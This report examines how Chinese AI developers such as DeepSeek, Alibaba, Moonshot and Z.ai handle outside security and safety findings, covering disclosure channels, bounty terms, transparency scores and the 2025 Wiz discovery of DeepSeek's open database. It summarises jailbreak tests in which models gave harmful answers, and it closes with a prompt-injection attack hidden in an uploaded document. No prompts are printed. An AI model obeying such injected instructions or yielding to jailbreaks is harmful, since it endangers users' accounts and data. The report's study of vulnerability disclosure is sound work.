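# How Chinese AI developers respond to outside safety and security reports

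## The developers, the kinds of finding and what counts as a response

Chinese AI companies learn about some of the faults in their models, websites and software from outside security firms, academics and independent testers. An outside report is a finding by any of these outsiders, whether they send it to the company or only publish it. Some outside reports lead to a repair almost at once, and others get no public answer.

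Outside researchers have made both kinds of finding about DeepSeek. In January 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open, and Wiz says the company closed it within an hour of being warned. In May 2026 Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. One of their tools was a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give answers its developer trained it to refuse. Somebody had posted it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on the new one.

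The same company was involved in both cases, so its general attitude to outsiders cannot fully explain the difference. Securing an open database is very different from fixing a jailbreak. It also matters whether anyone told the company about the problem, and outsiders often cannot see what it did next.

### Four developers

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a low-cost model that rivalled the leading American ones. It launched its current main model, V4.1-Flash, on 10 September (DeepSeek, 2026). A minor update followed on 17 October, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

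Alibaba, also from Hangzhou, is a large e-commerce company that now also develops AI. Its Qwen models are the world's most downloaded family of their kind, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. The newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November 2026.

Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. It introduced the current one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October 2026 in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model has about three trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

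Z.ai is the international brand of Zhipu, and much of the coverage still uses the name Zhipu, including TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). The company grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing and has since gone public (Beijing Municipal Government, *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*, 2026). Its latest model, GLM-5.4, reached paying subscribers on 23 November 2026 (TechNode, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*, 2026).

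### Hosted services and open weights

All four companies offer a hosted service, in which the model runs on the developer's own servers and users reach it by app, website or API (the connection through which other programs send it requests). The developer can change a hosted service at any time. In September 2026, for instance, DeepSeek gave four days' notice and then sent every API request for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash instead.

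Open weights are model files that anyone can download and run. DeepSeek also releases V4.1-Flash this way, publishing the files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use. A user needs only a few lines of code to load them, and the developer cannot control the copy after that. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* gives the example of Revolut, a financial company that had 2,000 engineers program with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on its own servers. If Z.ai made GLM-5.3 harder to jailbreak, Revolut's copy would stay the same until Revolut replaced it, and a user who wanted to keep the weakness could go on using the old file.

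This is why a server fault can disappear in minutes. An open database sits on a machine that the company controls, and an engineer who sets a password or blocks the connection has closed the hole for everybody at once. (Nothing the engineer does will bring back data that an intruder copied beforehand.)

A jailbreak exploits the way training shaped the model's answers, so the developer has to train the model further or add a filter that inspects requests and replies. The developer can do both on a hosted service. With open weights, people who run the model themselves can leave out the filter, and only those who download the next version get the further training.

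Struppek and colleagues also make this point about DeepSeek-V4-Pro: once a developer has released the weights, it cannot patch the copies. That does not fully explain their result, because they ran their attacks through DeepSeek's official API, where the company could have added a filter. V4-Pro was also a new release, so DeepSeek could have trained it against a jailbreak that was already public.

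Some developers now leave a gap between launching a model and releasing its weights. During that gap the company can still change the files that everyone will later copy, so a jailbreak report could do much more good then than a week after release. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its hosted service in late October and promised the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by 5 November, when TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) appeared. Z.ai promised the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after launch. For GLM-5.4 it has named no date and says only that it will finish hardening the model's safety first.

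Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot also removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro as a precaution, and that the model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, against 90.5% for a version without the precautions. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review from providers with revenue above $10 billion, which only affects large firms that respect licences.

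Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, though it says smaller open versions will follow. Whatever its reasons, Alibaba can still fix every copy of the model. Xataka's writer doubts that safety is the main motive for the delay at Z.ai, and calls safety the official argument for making users pay.

### Four kinds of finding

An exposed system is a server, database or account that the company has left open to people who should not have access, as in the Wiz finding. The cause is usually a wrong setting, and the company can fix it without anyone outside having to do anything.

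Software flaws are mistakes in the code that a company distributes, such as an app, a browser extension or a coding assistant that runs on the user's computer. Moonshot, for example, offers both a browser extension and a coding tool. A software flaw may let an attacker read files or run commands on the user's machine. It often has a CVE, a number that identifies it in a public catalog. The company can correct the code quickly, but if the program runs on the user's computer, the user stays at risk until the corrected version is installed. Exposed systems and software flaws are both ordinary security flaws, and companies have had decades to develop routines for handling them.

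Jailbreaks are newer, and they leave the software working as its programmers wrote it. In January 2025 the security company Kela got DeepSeek's model to produce instructions for bombs and untraceable toxins without breaking into anything. Fortune (2025) reported this in the same article as the open database, as is common, but the two findings call for very different responses from the company. Jailbreaks are also a matter of degree. In the V4-Pro test, the model refused every harmful request made directly but complied almost every time once the testers used one of three attacks. A developer with such a result has to decide how many attacks, and which ones, the model must withstand before the problem counts as solved.

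Bias and censorship are the hardest findings to pin down. A bias audit systematically tests whether a model's answers slant, leave things out or get worse depending on the topic or on who is asking. The evidence is a pattern across hundreds or thousands of answers, any one of which may look reasonable. The developer and the auditor may also disagree about whether the pattern is a fault, which seldom happens with other kinds of finding. Nobody at DeepSeek wanted the database open, but a developer may have intended the slant or may believe that the law requires it.

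### The life of a report

A report starts when someone notices a fault and checks that it is real. With an exposed system, the finder has to decide how far to go, because reading strangers' conversations to prove that they are readable does some of the harm the report warns about. Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what the database held. Jailbreak testers have an easier time because they can use their own accounts, repeat an attack across many requests and count how often it works, without touching anyone else's data.

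The finder then needs a way to contact the company, which can be a security mailbox, a form, a program that pays for reports, or an intermediary that passes reports on. If the company publishes none of these, the finder has to improvise. Wiz sent its findings to every email address and LinkedIn profile it could link to DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security*.

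An acknowledgement, which may be automatic, confirms only that the report arrived. Someone at the company then reproduces the fault, judges how serious it is and decides whether the company is responsible for fixing it. The company can still reject an accurate finding at this stage. For example, it may agree that a jailbreak works but reply that its program for reporting flaws covers only servers and code.

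Where the fault lies determines how a developer fixes it and how outsiders can confirm the fix. Anyone can check whether a database can still be reached from outside. A software fix usually comes with a new version number. With a hosted model, a tester can only retry the old attack to see whether it still works.

In coordinated disclosure, a finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Many finders skip the earlier steps, so the publication is itself the report. Struppek and colleagues say FAR.AI tells developers about flaws that developers can patch, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community so that developers and others can act on them. A finder who follows this practice and judges a flaw in open weights to be unpatchable may never contact the company, so the public record of contact is likely to be thinnest for these flaws.

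### Five outcomes that look like silence

Outsiders can't easily tell why a company has said nothing. There are at least five possible explanations, and they reflect very differently on the company.

The company may have published no address for such reports, leaving the finder to guess or give up. That is a failure of preparation, and it can happen at a company that would gladly have acted on the report. Wiz's staff did not know how to reach DeepSeek, a young company based in China.

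The finder may also never have sent a report. Academics who test twenty models for a paper may consider the paper sufficient notice. The company might still read it, but it would be unfair to say the company "did not respond" when nobody sent it a report.

Strictly, "no reply" means that a finder wrote to an address with a fair chance of reaching the right people and heard nothing back. To confirm this, a reader needs to know at least where and when the finder sent the message and how long they waited.

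A silent fix is a repair made after a report without any reply or public notice. The clearest example is the DeepSeek database. Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* reports that Wiz received no response, but the exposure ended within half an hour of its messages. That timing makes it very likely that the messages caused the repair. The inference is much weaker for models. DeepSeek replaced V4-Pro on its API in September 2026 and updated V4.1-Flash five weeks later, both for performance and cost reasons. If a jailbreak from the spring no longer works there, DeepSeek may have trained against it or may have blocked it by accident while changing something else. Only DeepSeek would know which, and it may not have checked.

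In the last of the five cases, the company rejects the finding, replying that the behaviour is intended, that the risk is too small, or that the matter is outside its program. This is a response, and sometimes a well-argued one, but unless one side publishes it, the public sees nothing, as in the other four cases.

One report can have several of these outcomes. Wiz had no channel for reporting to DeepSeek, then got no reply, and then DeepSeek silently fixed the problem. In its own post, Wiz wrote only that DeepSeek "promptly secured the exposure".

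Most published accounts, like that one, come from the finder. *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users' chat histories* (Nolan, 2025) attributes its account of the repair to Wiz. BusinessWorld's *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, cyber firm says* cites Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, for the statement that the data came down in less than an hour. Wiz sells security services and a striking discovery is good publicity, which is no reason to doubt the discovery. But these accounts leave out DeepSeek's side, including who read the messages and why nobody wrote back.

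Many finders also do not say whether they contacted the developer. Struppek and colleagues do not say whether they told DeepSeek about their results, or whether anybody had reported the older jailbreak to the company before they reused it. Their test shows that the weakness was still there in May 2026, but not that DeepSeek had rejected a report. Reports that a company handles privately leave no public trace, so the record probably undercounts both repairs and refusals.

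## Where an outsider can send a report, and on what terms

In January 2025 Wiz had to guess at addresses to reach DeepSeek. By the end of that year, DeepSeek's website had a "report a vulnerability" button at the bottom that opens an email to security@deepseek.com, according to the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) compiled that report for the December 2025 edition of its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they make public. It is unclear whether DeepSeek added the button because of Wiz.

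Alibaba and Tencent each have a security response center that receives vulnerability reports and rewards the useful ones. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, is a good comparison because it also has a chatbot, Yuanbao, and publishes detailed rules. Chinese law requires companies to keep some channel of this kind open, so the terms are better evidence of a company's attitude than the fact that the channel exists.

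| Company | Contact | Scope | Promised reply | Reward | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | security@deepseek.com | Not stated | None | None | None; terms bar testing without permission |
| Alibaba, bounty on HackerOne (2023 rules) | HackerOne | Web and server flaws on listed targets | 2 business days | $20 to $3,250 | Promise not to sue over testing within the rules |
| Alibaba, own response center | security.alibaba.com | Targets not on the HackerOne list, open-source projects | Not checked | Has paid rewards; current rates not checked | Not checked |
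| Moonshot AI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Z.ai | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | No public bounty found | Not checked |
| Tencent | security.tencent.com | Software and servers, including Yuanbao; not model prompts or answers | 1 working day | 20 to 14,300 yuan, plus bonuses | None; right to legal action reserved |
| ByteDance, for Lark only | security@larksuite.com | Lark office software | "As soon as possible" | Private bounty | Not checked |

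"Not checked" means the question is open, and the company may well have such a page. The same goes for the main response centers of ByteDance and Baidu, another large Chinese AI developer.

### What the response centers accept

Alibaba takes reports through its own response center and through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for stated kinds of flaw. The bounty is on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programs for many companies. Alibaba pays there only for flaws in listed targets and sends finders of anything else to the response center. The newest rules on HackerOne date from July 2023 and do not mention AI models.

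Alibaba pays $2,500 to $3,250 for a critical flaw in a listed target that involves buyers, sellers, trades or shops, and $1,000 to $1,300 for one in any other listed target. A flaw in Qwen's chat service would earn the lower rate at best, and only if the service were listed. The HackerOne program excludes Alibaba's open-source projects on GitHub, so anyone who finds a flaw in those has to write to the response center.

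The response center is much older than Qwen. Alibaba's *Hall Of Fame* honours outside researchers who were champions of its reward program in 2015, 2016 and 2017. In *Alibaba*, a 2019 profile for the HITB security conference, the center described itself as the company's point of contact for security and said it aimed for a safer e-commerce industry. So Alibaba has paid outsiders for a long time, mainly to protect a shopping business. This history does not show whether the center would treat a jailbreak of Qwen as a vulnerability.

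Outsiders can report flaws in Yuanbao to Tencent's security response center. The center's rules for handling and scoring vulnerabilities, *TSRC 漏洞处理和评分标准* (2025), list Yuanbao first among Tencent's core products, ahead of WeChat. A critical flaw in a core product earns 12,870 to 14,300 yuan (up to about $2,000), and a high-quality report of one can bring a bonus of more than 30,000 yuan. But Tencent pays nothing for reports of content risks that no security flaw has caused, such as someone coaxing a model into improper remarks, or of any problem with a model's prompts and answers. It does not accept these reports "for now".

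Tencent would therefore value a report from an outsider who got into other people's Yuanbao conversations, but would not accept one from an outsider who got Yuanbao to explain how to make a bomb. Even if it accepted jailbreaks, its standard of proof would suit them badly, because a jailbreak can be serious even if it succeeds only seven times in ten. Tencent scores a finding no higher than medium unless the finder supplies an exploit that works reliably, and it may ignore a report that it cannot reproduce.

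Foreign researchers may not learn any of this. Tencent's English page, *Bounty Policy* (2025), also lists Yuanbao as a core product. It names twelve main categories of flaw, all conventional, such as leaks of user data or commands run on a server. Its long list of exclusions does not mention models. Someone who read only the English page could send in a jailbreak in good faith and have Tencent turn it down under a rule published in Chinese.

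Tencent commits to a timetable for the findings it accepts. Staff confirm a report within one working day. They reach a verdict within three working days on the most serious flaws and on anything in a core product, and within seven on the rest. Product teams generally repair severe and high-risk flaws within 24 hours, medium ones within three working days and low ones within seven. Repairs to apps on users' devices take longer because they have to wait for a new version.

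Tencent also addresses the suspicion that it dismisses reports and then quietly fixes the flaws. It says "absolutely not", and that staff always give a reason when they set a report aside. But it says a flaw may still be fixed after its report is rejected. Staff may judge the flaw an ordinary bug and pass it to the product team, which decides whether to change anything, or a product change made for other reasons may remove it. To the finder, either kind of fix looks just like a silent one.

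Both companies require secrecy in return. On HackerOne, Alibaba forbids participants to discuss any vulnerability, even a resolved one, without its express consent. Tencent requires written authorisation before anyone publishes, and can cancel rewards and close accounts if they publish without it. Its Chinese rules also cover how it handled the report. Unlike ordinary coordinated disclosure, these rules let either company withhold consent indefinitely.

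The confidentiality terms of paid reporting channels probably distort the public record. Someone who reports through one may never be free to describe what happened, even if the company responded well, while people who got no reply or never contacted the company are not bound by such terms. The companies with the most organised channels may therefore have the fewest publicly known successes.

ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, has similar terms for Lark, its office software. Lark's *Reporting security vulnerabilities* offers a private bounty and an email address, and also bans discussion of flaws, even resolved ones. It applies only to Lark, so it doesn't cover findings about Doubao.

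### Testing first and writing afterwards

Alibaba's HackerOne rules contain a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. Alibaba treats testing within the rules as authorised and promises that "we will not initiate legal action against you". If someone else sues the researcher, Alibaba will make it known that the researcher complied with the policy. Tencent makes no such promise in either document. It reserves the right to take legal action against people who use testing as a pretext to harm users, disrupt its business, steal data or publish a flaw before it is fixed.

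DeepSeek invites vulnerability reports, but its terms of use forbid most of the work that leads to them. In clause 3.5, as Stanford CRFM quotes it, users agree not to attack DeepSeek's services, systems, networks or models, or "probe, scan, or test vulnerabilities in the software system or network without permission".

A researcher who reports a vulnerability to security@deepseek.com may have to admit to breaking DeepSeek's terms. Suppose they change one number in the request the app uses to fetch old conversations, and a stranger's conversation comes back. They have tested for a vulnerability without permission, which breaks the terms, and a useful report has to describe the test in enough detail for an engineer to repeat it. Their account is probably tied to their email address or phone number. DeepSeek has not said how it treats researchers in this position, when it will reply, or when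 they may publish.

A researcher could ask for permission first, but DeepSeek has published no procedure for granting it, and the mailbox is the only obvious place to ask. Someone who has only noticed something odd has little to show, and might wait weeks while the flaw stays open. Reporting anonymously is safer, but it means giving up credit and makes follow-up questions harder. The researcher could also publish without telling DeepSeek, which exposes users, or drop the matter. The clause discourages signed emails to the mailbox, even though all of these alternatives are worse for DeepSeek.

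It is unclear how much this deters people in practice. Companies often write such clauses to target criminals and never use them against outsiders who are trying to help. The terms also bind users, and a security firm that scans DeepSeek's servers from outside may never have accepted them, although it would still have to consider the law on computer intrusion. DeepSeek (2026) last updated the terms on 27 March 2026, so researchers should check the current wording before relying on this.

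DeepSeek's terms are less clear about jailbreak testing. The ban on testing covers the "software system or network", which does not obviously include a model's answers. But the ban on attacks names models, and DeepSeek could call a jailbreak an attack. Testers who pay for the API face the same uncertainty, because DeepSeek binds developers on its platform to the general terms as well as to a separate agreement.

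Alibaba is more explicit about Qwen Chat, its hosted chatbot. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes terms that forbid users to probe or test its security measures, or to "jailbreak" the service by prompt injection (slipping instructions into the text that a model processes) or other means. Alibaba also forbids users to interact with the service's content in an automated manner. That rule would prohibit most bias audits, since auditors are unlikely to type every question by hand. The safe harbor on HackerOne is for testing within that program's rules, so it may not cover Qwen Chat.

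Almost none of these restrictions apply to downloaded models. DeepSeek releases its weights under the MIT licence, and Stanford CRFM found no restrictions on users in the Apache 2.0 licence of the Qwen3 model it examined. A researcher can attack a private copy without touching the developer's servers. The legal risk is therefore greatest on the hosted service, which is the only place where the developer could act on a report immediately. Outsiders can test Qwen4-Max only through the hosted service, because Alibaba has not released its weights.

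### What earns a point in the transparency index

Indicators 77 to 81 of Stanford's index cover these matters. DeepSeek scored 0 on all five. Alibaba scored 0 on 78 to 81, with the comment that the developer provides no information.

Indicator 77 requires a public bug bounty that includes the model. To earn the point, a developer must describe which flaws are in and out of scope, how to submit one, and what rewards or recognition a finder can expect. For Indicator 78, the developer must explain how an outsider can disclose a flaw in the model and what happens next, such as how long the finder must wait before publishing. Indicator 79 requires a safe harbor promise that covers AI flaws as well as software security. The promise must depend on standards for the researcher's conduct, so that the company cannot decide each case as it likes.

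Of the other two indicators, one covers attacks on the model, such as a data breach, and the other covers harm people do with it, such as a disinformation campaign. For each, the developer must state how to report an incident, how quickly it will respond, and whether and when it publishes the results.

A developer can also earn each of the first three points by stating plainly that it has no bounty, no disclosure policy or no protection for researchers. DeepSeek could therefore have gained three points without changing its conduct. Its zeros are evidence that it has not explained itself, which is a failing because people who find problems have to guess at the consequences of reporting them. The zeros are weaker evidence about what DeepSeek does with a report, since it acted quickly on Wiz's warning even though Wiz could find no reporting channel.

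Stanford CRFM's scoring of the mailbox is also slightly inconsistent. It mentions the mailbox under the two incident indicators, but under indicator 78 it wrote that DeepSeek provides no information, even though an email address is one of the two things that indicator requires. DeepSeek would still have scored 0 because it does not explain what happens after a disclosure.

The safe harbor score is also debatable. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek 0 because its terms rule out vulnerability research. But a developer can also earn credit on this indicator by stating clearly that researchers have no protection, and a ban on testing comes close to that. The best defence of the score is that a ban leaves open the main question of whether DeepSeek would take action against somebody who broke it in good faith.

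### The bounty that the Future of Life Institute did not find

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*. The index has the same entry for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud: "No public bug bounty program identified." The institute collected its evidence up to 3 June 2026. Moonshot was not among the nine companies.

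The institute's entry for DeepSeek agrees with Stanford's finding, but its entry for Alibaba conflicts with the company's HackerOne bounty and response center. This is probably because the institute's indicator mainly covers model behaviour, such as jailbreaks and manipulation, and excludes conventional software bugs. Alibaba's HackerOne rules offer no reward for jailbreaks, so on that reading the Alibaba entry is correct.

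But the institute did not apply the same reading to xAI, the American maker of Grok. It describes xAI's bounty at length, including average payments and response times, while noting that xAI excludes model behaviour altogether. By that standard, it should have described Alibaba's HackerOne program too. It may have missed the program because it was grading Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm, whereas the program centres on shopping sites. Alibaba has paid outsiders for reports of software flaws for a decade, despite what the institute's entry might suggest, but there is no sign that it pays for reports of faults in how Qwen behaves.

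Z.ai is harder to assess because there is no response center to compare with its entry. The institute does credit Z.ai with some meaningful incident-response infrastructure, so the company may have people who deal with reports even without a bounty.

### What Western companies pay for

The same index shows that Western companies differ widely. Mistral, the leading French developer, also has no public bounty. Meta pays up to $30,000, but only for privacy and security faults such as extracting a model's training data. Three companies pay for some findings about what a model does:

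| Company | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks on harmful biological questions | $35,000 | Private program; participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 on five biological questions, April to June 2026 | $25,000 | By invitation or application; non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | Abuse and security flaws in its AI products | $20,000 | Anyone outside sanctioned territories |

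The two largest rewards are only for universal jailbreaks in biology, where the companies fear that a model could help someone make a weapon. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model past its refusals on a range of questions. Google's program covers more and pays most for "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes an AI product do something harmful. Google also lets researchers decide when to publish and asks only for advance notice, a much looser condition than Tencent's or Alibaba's.

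Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might well have paid nothing either for the old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anthropic pays for novel jailbreaks, and this one was already public. OpenAI would have required it to work on all five biological questions within a two-month window. Google generally does not accept jailbreaks.

These exclusions are common across the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among the policies that mentioned AI flaws, all nine that named unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of the eleven that named jailbreaks accepted those. Ten policies accepted reports of harmful or insecure output, and twelve excluded them.

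The companies give fairly consistent reasons in the policies that Piao and colleagues studied. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that full prevention may be infeasible. OpenAI says such problems are not standalone flaws it can fix directly and take substantial research to solve. Meta excludes results that nobody can consistently reproduce, and Tencent has a similar rule. These are reasonable grounds for not paying for each bug, but weaker grounds for not accepting reports. Piao and colleagues point out that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation make up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents, while just 5% of the companies accept reports of that kind. They recommend a dedicated place to report such findings, though they don't ask for bounties on them.

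OpenAI and the code-hosting company GitHub are among eight Western companies that exclude model problems from their bounties but give finders another, unpaid way to report them, such as a form or a separate email address. A few programs also cover bias. Skyscanner, a travel search company, publishes a sample question for testers looking for it.

DeepSeek was also in the study's sample, where 21 of the 264 companies had only an address and no formal process. Developers of the underlying models usually do better. Only 8% of them had no channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws or products in their policies. DeepSeek has never said what its mailbox is for. A jailbreak report sent there breaks no published rule on scope, but the finder cannot know whether anyone at the company considers it their job to handle it.

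Even when a company pays for such reports, most lead to no change. In the first year after Google began to reward reports of flaws in its generative AI products, it received more than 140 reports and paid out over $50,000, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one report in six led a product team to act on the problem, roughly the same rate as for Google's other bounties. If a finder sees no change after writing to a Chinese developer, the developer may have neglected the report, or this may just be the usual outcome.

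## DeepSeek's exposed database

Wiz examined DeepSeek's systems in January 2025 without a request from DeepSeek, which had no bug bounty and no security address that Wiz could find. DeepSeek had released R1 on 20 January, and Wiz started looking soon after the company became famous, according to *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History* (Crouse, 2025).

### Two open ports

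Wiz began by listing DeepSeek's subdomains, the addresses under deepseek.com where the company runs its services. It found about 30 that anyone on the internet could reach. Most were unsurprising, such as the chatbot, the status page and the documentation for programmers.

A server accepts connections through numbered ports, and ordinary web traffic uses ports 80 and 443. Wiz also tried other ports and found 8123 and 9000 open on two hosts, dev.deepseek.com and oauth2callback.deepseek.com. These ports led to a ClickHouse database that required no password. ClickHouse is a free program that companies often use to store and search logs, which are records of what their software does.

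ClickHouse has a built-in web page for running queries in SQL, the standard database language. Wiz opened this page and listed the tables. One, log_stream, held more than a million entries, the oldest from 6 January 2025. The entries included users' conversations in plain text, API keys (secret codes that identify a program or customer to a service) and details of DeepSeek's internal systems.

The date of the oldest entry does not show when the database became public. DeepSeek may have started the log on 6 January and opened the ports later, or it may have been deleting old entries from a database that had been open much longer.

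Wiz found the exposed database within minutes. Nir Ohfeld, its head of vulnerability research, said such exposures are usually in a neglected service that takes hours to find, but this one was "at the front door", Engadget reported. Anyone else scanning DeepSeek that month could have found it as easily.

### What Wiz left alone

The open page gave visitors full control of the database, so an intruder could have read, altered or deleted records. Depending on DeepSeek's settings, an intruder might also have used a ClickHouse command to copy files and passwords from the server. Wiz did not try this, and describes its work as "enumeration", or listing what was there.

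But a list of table names would not have told Wiz that the log contained conversations, so its staff must have read at least some entries. Silicon UK reports that the prompts Wiz viewed were in Chinese. CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* describes the researchers extracting chat histories and keys. "Enumeration" therefore slightly understates what they did, though a small sample was probably justified, because a warning that strangers can read customers' chats is harder to ignore than one about an open port.

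Because Wiz stopped there, it could not say whether an intruder could have moved from the database into DeepSeek's other systems, and only DeepSeek could investigate that.

### From discovery to closure

Wiz has not published the date it found the database. CyberScoop reported that the discovery came "earlier this month", and because R1's success prompted Wiz's interest, it was most likely in the last third of January. Wiz sent its messages to DeepSeek on Wednesday 29 January, according to Ars Technica's *DeepSeek’s chat histories and internal data were publicly exposed*, and published its findings the same day. That day was Lunar New Year's Day, a public holiday in China.

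| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 January | Oldest entry in the exposed log |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| Probably 20 to 29 January | Wiz finds the database |
| 28 January | Italy's data protection authority sends DeepSeek questions about personal data |
| 29 January | Wiz writes to DeepSeek, the database closes, and Wiz publishes |
| 30 January | Italy's authority restricts DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data |

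Wiz says it told DeepSeek "immediately", but if the dates from CyberScoop and Ars Technica are both right, several days may have passed between the discovery and the messages of 29 January. The chats in the log may therefore have stayed exposed after the discovery for much longer than the half hour that most accounts mention. Wiz may have spent some of that time looking for a contact, and a published security address might have shortened the delay.

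Accounts of how quickly DeepSeek responded range from half an hour to "within hours", but nearly all of them seem to come from Wiz. Luttwak told Reuters it took less than an hour (Satter, 2025, *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*). The half hour reported by Silicon UK, Engadget and Ars Technica probably comes from Wiz's conversations with WIRED, which Futurism credits for the story of the messages. Futurism wrote "within an hour". CyberScoop names no source for "within hours".

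These versions are compatible, because a repair made in 30 minutes was also made within an hour and within hours. Contact and publication fell on the same day, so the repair cannot have taken much longer than a few hours. The outlets all relied on the same firm, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Wiz's publication of the exact addresses and ports is a better check, because any reader could have tested whether the database was still open.

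The Techstrong article *DeepSeek Exposed Sensitive Data to Internet* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it "promptly secured" the database, but those words are Wiz's. The error could lead readers to conclude wrongly that DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged the report.

### Whether DeepSeek ever answered

Like Wiz, journalists got no reply from DeepSeek. Satter got no immediate answer for Reuters, and CyberScoop got none either. Communications of the ACM's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) also reports that DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. DeepSeek reportedly had no public relations staff at the time, which may explain why it did not answer the press.

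Dataconomy's *Il database di DeepSeek era spalancato gli hacker sono entrati* (2025) contradicts this, reporting that DeepSeek acknowledged the database problem in an update on 29 January and said it was working on a fix. No other coverage of the case mentions such an update, and DeepSeek is unlikely to have announced work on a fix that took it half an hour. Dataconomy may have confused the update with DeepSeek's public notice that week about "large-scale malicious attacks" that had disrupted new registrations, as TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history* notes. An entry for 29 January on DeepSeek's status page would settle whether DeepSeek posted the update.

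Unless such an entry exists, DeepSeek fixed the exposure without announcing it. It is also not known to have notified the users whose conversations were in the log.

DeepSeek has not publicly explained how the database came to be exposed. InfoQ's *DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information Highlights AI Security Risks* cites a message in which ClickHouse's chief executive pointed out that the software does not accept outside connections by default. Somebody must therefore have changed a setting. The ordinary explanation is a mistake by DeepSeek's own staff. InfoQ also reports a social-media user's theory that attackers did it. There is no evidence for this theory, but DeepSeek has published nothing that would rule it out.

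Even after DeepSeek closed the database, anyone who had already copied an API key could go on using it until DeepSeek cancelled it. Outsiders do not know whether DeepSeek replaced the exposed keys. Luttwak thought Wiz was probably not the first to find the database, because it was so easy to find. Engadget reported no evidence that anyone else had found it, but such evidence would be in DeepSeek's own records.

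No regulator is known to have opened a public inquiry into the leak itself. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025) links the leak to inquiries by Italian and Australian regulators. Wiz's report could not have prompted the Italian inquiry, because the Italian authority, the Garante, sent its questions on 28 January, the day before Wiz published. *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, by the lawyer D'Ottavio (2025), explains that the authority was following up a complaint from the consumer group Altroconsumo. The Garante asked what data DeepSeek collected, on what legal basis, and where the company stored them.

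The Garante's announcement of its order two days later, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), does not mention the leak either. South Korea's privacy commission published findings on DeepSeek in April 2025, chiefly that the company had sent user data abroad without telling users or getting their permission, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). If DeepSeek reported the leak to the Chinese authorities, as incident-reporting rules may have required, that report is not public.

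### Why this report was easy to act on

DeepSeek controlled the database, so it could fix the exposure without waiting for a supplier or for users to install anything. InfoQ reports that DeepSeek restricted public access and took the database off the internet. One engineer with the right permissions can do that, and the fix inconvenienced no customers because none needed the database to be public. The report was also easy to check, since whoever read Wiz's message could open the address in a browser and see the tables.

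The database was also clearly not meant to be open. The exposure threatened DeepSeek as well as its users, since it revealed internal keys and perhaps offered a way into the company's servers, in a week when attackers were already disrupting its service. DeepSeek therefore had good reason to close the database even if it didn't care about outside researchers, so the case is weak evidence of how it would respond to a report of a flaw that was expensive to fix and mainly harmed other people.

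The episode shows that a message sent to guessed addresses could reach someone at DeepSeek with the power to act within half an hour, even on a public holiday. Many larger companies might not have managed that. But DeepSeek's engineers were probably watching their systems closely that week, which was an unusual one, and the same message might have gone unread a month earlier. If Luttwak is right that other people had found the database, one of them may have warned DeepSeek before Wiz did and been ignored, and Wiz would have had no way of knowing.

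### Other flaws in DeepSeek's website

A few other reports about DeepSeek's website make the Wiz case look less like an isolated one. In late 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that DeepSeek's chat page would run code that the chatbot had written into its answers. This is a form of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a trusted web page to run the attacker's code. Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* that an attacker could have taken over a user's account by hiding instructions in a document the user uploaded.

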